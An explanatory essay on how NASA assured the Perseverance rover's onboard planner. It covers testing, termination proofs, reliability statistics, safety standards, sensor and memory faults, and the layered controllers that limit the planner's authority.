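Because the planner cannot backtrack, it may leave out an activity that the rover had time for. Suppose a one-hour photograph can be taken at any time between 10 and 12 o'clock, but a one-hour drive must take place between 10 and 11. If the planner schedules the photograph at 10, the drive no longer fits. A planner that could backtrack would move the photograph to 11 and keep both.

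*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the planner takes six seconds on average per scheduling cycle. A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second. It starts and stops activities and can move them slightly earlier or later. If an activity fails or ends much too early or late, the planner makes a new schedule.

### What the developers checked before using it

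The developers derived a formula for how the planner's computing time grows with its input. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives the full version, whose fastest-growing part simplifies to:

- (8 + 128 × (1 + p)³) × n³

Here n is the number of activities and p is the number of heating periods before them. Doubling the number of activities multiplies this part by eight. By comparison, trying every possible order would mean checking about 3.6 million orders for 10 activities and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. The planner also caps how many activities it considers at once and keeps the rest on a waiting list, so n can't grow without limit.

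The developers also proved that the planner always finishes, by showing that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the algorithm. This analysis helped lead them to replace an earlier numerical search for the right heating time with a table, because looking up a value takes constant time and is certain to end.

Chien lists this work under informal methods, although a termination proof establishes a precise property of an algorithm. The developers proved termination by hand, and their proof covers the algorithm rather than the code on the rover. The proof also does not establish that the planner is safe, since a planner that always finishes can still schedule a drive while the motors are cold.

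The Perseverance team checked the planner's code with reviews, coding rules and the static analyser CodeSonar, and used two other tools to detect memory errors during tests. Parjan and Gaines report that the mission's software developers, including members of the planner's team, also used model checking, but they don't say that it covered the planner. Chien's *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022) mentions only static analysers as formal methods for the planner. Perseverance is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that a planner's behaviour must be proved, since the team still used formal tools.

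Testing took much of the effort. For the first release, engineers checked 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating, where the planner has to account for the time of day, devices that share a heater, and heating that continues while the rover sleeps.

In one test, activity B may start if activity A has succeeded or if activity X has not been scheduled, but the plan contains no activity X. The engineers then make A fail. In ordinary logic, B could start because X has not been scheduled. But the requirements treat any condition on an unknown activity as false, so B must stay blocked. With this convention, a misspelt name can keep the rover from performing an activity but can't remove a restriction.

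Perseverance had been on Mars since February 2021, so the team could also test the planner on converted versions of plans that had already run there. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that this real data replaced formal Monte Carlo testing, which varies conditions at random. They think Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from the landing. Their later count of 182 test cases and 59 problem reports covers more than the first release.

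The mission introduced the planner gradually. *Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials on Mars in 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and radio contacts, and the third covered a whole Martian day, or sol, with real activities. In regular use, the mission at first let the planner only shift activities in time, and later let it reorder them. The mission never switched on some of the planner's functions, because their benefit didn't justify the effort of testing and preparing them for operations.

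### The record on Mars

The most recent figures are in an abstract by Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, for a talk of the same name as his 2025 presentation:

| | Up to 25 September 2025 | Up to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 656 | Over 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 10,688 | About 16 per sol |
| Activities requested by people | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
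| Rock cores collected | 8 | More than 10 |

Up to September 2025, the mission had returned to the master sequence only for planned reasons, once while the Sun stood between Earth and Mars and once for a software update, and never because of an anomaly.

The planner's software still had flaws, and Gaines counts five anomaly reports from the first year that involved them. In two of these cases the rover lost an activity, once because the activity was never scheduled and once because the planner rejected a plan file that had arrived in an unusual way. Waldram counts 25 anomalies by early 2025, using a wider definition that includes the new tools and procedures on Earth.

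Five anomalies is roughly what one would expect from very good software. Chien's 2022 paper cites rates of remaining defects of 0.1 per thousand lines for the space shuttle's avionics, 0.2 for leading software companies and 1.4 in a broader survey. The planner has about 45,000 lines, so these rates would give about 5, 9 and 63 defects. The comparison is rough, since an anomaly is not the same as a defect and some defects may not have caused trouble yet.

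The CASPER planner helped run NASA's Earth Observing One satellite from 2004 to 2017. According to Chien's 2022 paper, its developers reviewed more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite, and used formal methods only in a limited way. They ran static analysers and generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's specifications.

### What else protected the rover

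Perseverance's planner doesn't have direct control of the hardware. Gaines describes the layers below it, which also protect the rover from mistakes in commands written by people:

- One layer checks the constraints on each activity and settles conflicts over resources.
- Fault monitors watch the power draw, the battery charge, the temperatures and other quantities.
- Another monitor watches the health of the flight software itself.
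- The team added monitors for errors in the plan and in the estimate of the battery charge.

The planner's authority is also limited. It can't change the times of radio contacts. It starts command sequences that people have written, so it chooses when a drive happens but not what the wheels do. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the same program that handles sleep requests from Earth, and that program checks that sleep won't interfere with a radio contact.

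Together these layers perform many of the functions of an execution controller. The case therefore supports the first half of the LAAS proposal, that something simpler should stand between the planner and the hardware, but it is evidence against the second half, that this layer must be proved correct. That evidence is tentative, because parts of the lower layers may have been formally checked. Chien's 2022 paper reports that the Curiosity team searched critical concurrent code with SPIN, and Parjan and Gaines say that the Mars 2020 developers reused Curiosity's formal methods.

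People provide further protection. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, describe how the mission validates commands on a version of the flight software that runs on Earth. The operators also check flight rules. Of the roughly 800 rules, only about 60 were checked automatically when the rover landed. Each plan covers 1.7 sols on average, after which the operators can examine the results and change the next plan. A delivery or household robot will rarely have a team like this.

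The published counts don't show how often a lower layer stopped a dangerous request from the planner, so the planner may have been very reliable, or the layers below it may have been essential. Kim and colleagues accept reliability as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to a hazard, for example by a measured reduction in unsafe states. By that standard, the 384 completed plans are better evidence that the planner is useful than that it is safe.

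### What a clean record can prove

The record does put a limit on how often the mission has to abandon the planner. Let q be the chance of a forced return to the master sequence on any one sol. If sols are independent, the chance of 656 sols without one is (1 − q)⁶⁵⁶. The largest q for which this is still at least 5% is:

- q = 1 − 0.05^(1/656) ≈ 0.0046

With 95% confidence, the rate of forced returns is at most about 0.46% per sol, or one every 219 sols on average (about three per Martian year). The true rate may be far lower, but 656 sols without a forced return are too few to show it. If there were also no forced returns up to sol 700 of the planner's use, the limit falls only to 0.43%.

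Sols aren't fully independent, because one plan often covers several. Counting plans instead gives a limit of 0.78% per plan. Counting the 10,688 scheduling cycles would give a much lower limit, but cycles on the same sol share a plan, the weather and the condition of the rover, so they aren't independent trials.

The calculation covers forced returns, not dangerous failures. A planner can lose an activity without endangering anything, and a single dangerous failure can end a mission that has gone years without a forced return.

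For dangerous failures, engineers often want rates far below what one robot can demonstrate. Suppose the target is fewer than one per million hours. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To reach 95% confidence, the robot must run for:

- T = −ln(0.05) / 0.000001 ≈ 3,000,000 hours

The planner would have to run continuously for 342 years, or about 3 million hours, without a dangerous failure. That is 185 times as long as Perseverance's 656 sols, which amount to about 16,200 hours. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

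Testing is faster with a fleet, since a thousand identical robots need only 3,000 hours each, or 125 days of continuous operation. But they have to run the same software under conditions like those of later use, and a substantial update restarts the count. The method also exposes the public to the robots before anyone has shown that they are safe. This is the best argument for proof, which can cover rare sequences of commands before the first robot leaves the factory.

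Engineers could also test the planner and controller separately, which would require neither a proof nor 342 years of driving. Suppose an accident requires both a dangerous command from the planner and a controller that fails to block it. If the planner sends fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and the controller misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them, there will be fewer than one accident of this kind per million hours. About 3,000 hours without a dangerous command would support the first figure. To support the second, engineers could send the controller about 3,000 dangerous commands and confirm that it blocks them all. Each result has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

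Testing a filter can thus provide strong evidence with reasonable effort, but only if the test commands resemble those a faulty planner would send, including their timing. For example, 3,000 requests sent to an idle robot could easily miss a deadlock like the Remote Agent's. If a controller has only a few yes-or-no variables, engineers might as well check every state, which is a simple form of model checking.

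### Why JPL didn't prove more

Chien's 2022 paper is by no means hostile to formal methods. It argues that testing and reviews scale badly as autonomous software becomes more complex, and that formal methods may be the best chance of making it reliable. But it names four obstacles, which also apply to a controller:

- **Specification:** somebody has to write down both the meaning of the program and the property to prove, and either can be wrong.
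- **Representation:** spacecraft combine geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several time scales, which many formal languages handle poorly.
- **Tractability:** a complete search is often too large. A partial search can find errors but, like a test, can't establish that there are none.
- **Expertise:** the model checking on Curiosity was the work of world-class specialists.

A small controller reduces the last three problems. R2C's rules, for example, compile automatically into a small diagram. The specification problem remains, because even a single rule can forbid too little or too much.

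Formal verification would be harder for Perseverance's planner, because a useful safety property would have to cover the temperature of each device, the battery charge and the sleep cycle over several sols. JPL could have tried to prove narrower properties of the layers below the planner, such as "no motor starts below its minimum temperature". It is unclear whether that would have been worthwhile, since the mission already had fault monitors for temperature and a team that reviewed the results.

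### What standards and laws require

In *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software*, Ingrand expected certification agencies to make companies "prove" that their most critical software is robust. His *Verification of Autonomous Robots* uses the weaker word "show", which fits the main standards better.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the target in the calculation above. The 2010 edition recommends formal methods for software at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify doing so. The edition also recommends monitors that are separate from the function they monitor, and advises against using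 artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

In aviation, DO-333 describes how manufacturers can use formal methods to meet the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. It permits formal analysis but does not require it, and manufacturers must still run some tests on the actual flight computer. DO-178C also contains an argument very close to that of LAAS. A safety monitor must meet the assurance level set by the worst failure of the function it monitors, but that function may then qualify for a lower level if the monitor is independent. Both documents date from 2011 and have no special rules for learned software.

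ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, requires safety functions such as a protective stop to reach a specified level of reliability, whichever program generates the robot's movements. It doesn't require these functions to be formally verified.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, doesn't require formal methods either, but the control system of an autonomous machine must keep it within its defined task and space. An outside body must assess machinery in which a component with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour performs a safety function. A manufacturer may avoid this assessment if the learned software only plans and a conventional controller is responsible for safety, so companies have a legal reason to keep the planner separate from the safety controller.

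None of these texts requires a formal proof for a robot's execution controller. The strongest pressure to provide one comes from IEC 61508 at its highest safety integrity level, and from the difficulty of showing a very low failure rate any other way. Insurers could still ask for more than the law requires.

### When the sensor reports are wrong or missing

Verifying the controller is not sufficient because, as Kim and colleagues point out, making one layer safer doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A verified controller still depends on its sensors, which can miss people. The security robot in the Californian shopping centre, for example, failed to detect the toddler it hit.

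Such failures are common outside the laboratory. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, cite Carlson's analysis of ground robots on military and rescue missions. The robots often stopped completely. Carlson found human mistakes as well as faults in the robots' moving parts, sensors, power supply, communications and control systems.

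The Perseverance rover measures its movement by visual odometry, which tracks ground features from one picture to the next. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. But on one 75-metre stretch near the top of the rim of Jezero Crater, the ground was so featureless that it failed 34 times, which was 42% of all failures up to December 2025. Two drives ended early as a result.

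The rover could recognise these failures because the program found no answer instead of a wrong one. For the next drive, the operators switched off the usual response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have spun in place for the equivalent of 20 metres. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink.

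A wrong report is harder to recognise. The usual remedy is to compare it with something else. Crestani and colleagues describe three kinds of check:

- A timing check raises an alarm if a report doesn't arrive in time.
- A reasonableness check tests whether a value is possible at all.
- A model-based check compares a measurement with a prediction, and a large difference suggests a fault.

Suppose a rover's wheels have turned enough to travel 5 metres, but its cameras indicate that it has moved only 3. The difference could mean that the wheels are slipping or that the cameras are wrong. If an independent third measurement also gives 3 metres, slip is the more likely explanation. With only two measurements, the robot can detect the disagreement but can't tell which one to trust, so it should act as if the more dangerous possibility is true. Even three measurements can agree on a wrong value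 if they share a source of error, such as a map with the wrong scale.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A controller can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. Crestani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a robot to deal with every possible fault, and recommend identifying the ones that matter most for the mission. That is sensible, but it means the rules won't cover some faults.

Operators adjusted some parameters to protect Perseverance from abrupt braking. Afterwards, the steering motors repeatedly stopped with high electrical currents, although the ground was easy and nothing was blocking the wheels. Maimone and colleagues trace this to the adjustment, which had stopped the software from monitoring the motors' movement after releasing them. As a result, the software drove the motors badly at the next start. Extending the monitoring time to 120 seconds solved the problem.

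Nobody had foreseen this cause, but a general limit on the motor current caught its effect. A rule about a physical quantity is more robust than a list of forbidden commands because it covers many causes. The current limit works whether the cause is a rock, a worn bearing or a wrong parameter.

General limits miss some hazards, though. When engineers tested the rover's driving system for a longer life, they found that it used its brakes far more often on Mars than they had assumed. Each use was permitted and safe on its own, but the wear that accumulated over years was a hazard. A controller would detect it only if someone had programmed it to count brake uses and enforce a limit.

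Terrain can also be harder to drive on than it looks. The route up a hill called Summerland Trail looked simple to the planning team, with slopes of 15 to 20 degrees and ground like that of earlier drives. But the soil was so loose that many drives stopped with faults, even after the operators raised the slip limits. They eventually drove across the slope and backwards to reach firmer ground.

The best available remedy is a systematic hazard analysis before the robot goes into service, such as the one in the SMOF method, and a procedure for extending it afterwards. After every anomaly, someone should ask which rule would have caught it. If that requires a new rule, the team has to repeat the proof with the rule included. This is practical when the proof is automatic, but if it took experts months, the team may be reluctant to change anything.

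### When stopping is not safe

An execution controller also needs a state in which the robot can safely do nothing. Many robots have such a state, but it can depend on what the robot is doing.

Perseverance's planner normally saves energy by putting the rover to sleep when it has nothing to do. But Waldram explains that the switch for the heater on the arm that handles rock samples puts an extra mechanical load on the arm. During some work with this arm, operators therefore have to force the rover to stay awake through several activities to keep the force measurements accurate and prevent damage, so a rule such as "in case of doubt, sleep" would be wrong.

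The brakes are another example. They have teeth, and the motors can shift slightly between the teeth overnight. When the rover releases the brakes in the morning, a motor may jerk and scrape the teeth while they are still engaged. The engineers therefore began to short-circuit the motors during the release, which makes the motors resist movement. On a steep slope, or with a wheel resting on a rock, the outside force could overcome this resistance and turn the motor, so the engineers use the technique only for the first movement after the rover wakes, when it is still standing where it parked safely the day before.

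In both cases the same action protects the robot in one situation and harms it in another. Controller synthesis can handle this only if the model's builders know about details such as the heater switch.

If a robot ends up in such a situation anyway, it needs help. Crestani and colleagues write that robots usually switch themselves off in a safe state when they can't recover, which ends the mission. They suggest letting a remote operator take over temporarily instead. This works for a search robot that can wait in the rubble, but an operator may respond too late if a robot is crushing someone.

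### Faulty tools and faulty memory

A proof also assumes that the software tools and the computer work correctly. A defective code generator caused the hang on Dala, for example. Verified compilers such as the one for CakeML are the best remedy for defective tools, but they don't protect against broken hardware.

Perseverance carries a commercial processor that served as the radio base for its helicopter. The mission now uses it to compare pictures taken from the ground with maps made from orbit, because it is more than 20 times as fast as the main computer. But the processor's memory isn't protected against radiation. Maimone and colleagues report that operators noticed a problem when the same program, given the same pictures, returned slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. A memory test found at least 46 weak bits, which flipped from 1 to 0 within seconds. Flips were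 more frequent at higher temperatures.

A flip like this could make a proven controller unsafe. Suppose the toy rover's controller stores "arm unstowed" as 1 and "arm stowed" as 0. If a weak bit holds the 1, it soon flips to 0, and the controller lets the rover drive with its arm unstowed, even though the program has followed its rules and the proof is correct. A better encoding would use two bits, 10 for stowed and 01 for unstowed. If either 1 flips to 0, the result is 00, which represents neither position, and the controller can refuse to let the rover drive.

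The Perseverance team wrote software that avoids the parts of memory with known weak bits. The rover also repeats the computation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical answers, and the rover used the result to correct its position.

Running a program twice on the same computer catches errors that come and go, but not a permanently wrong bit that affects both runs in the same way, or a programming error, which produces the same wrong answer every time. A second computer helps with the permanent memory fault, and a proof or a differently designed program helps with the programming error. It is therefore reasonable to want both a proof and redundant hardware for a controller that protects people.
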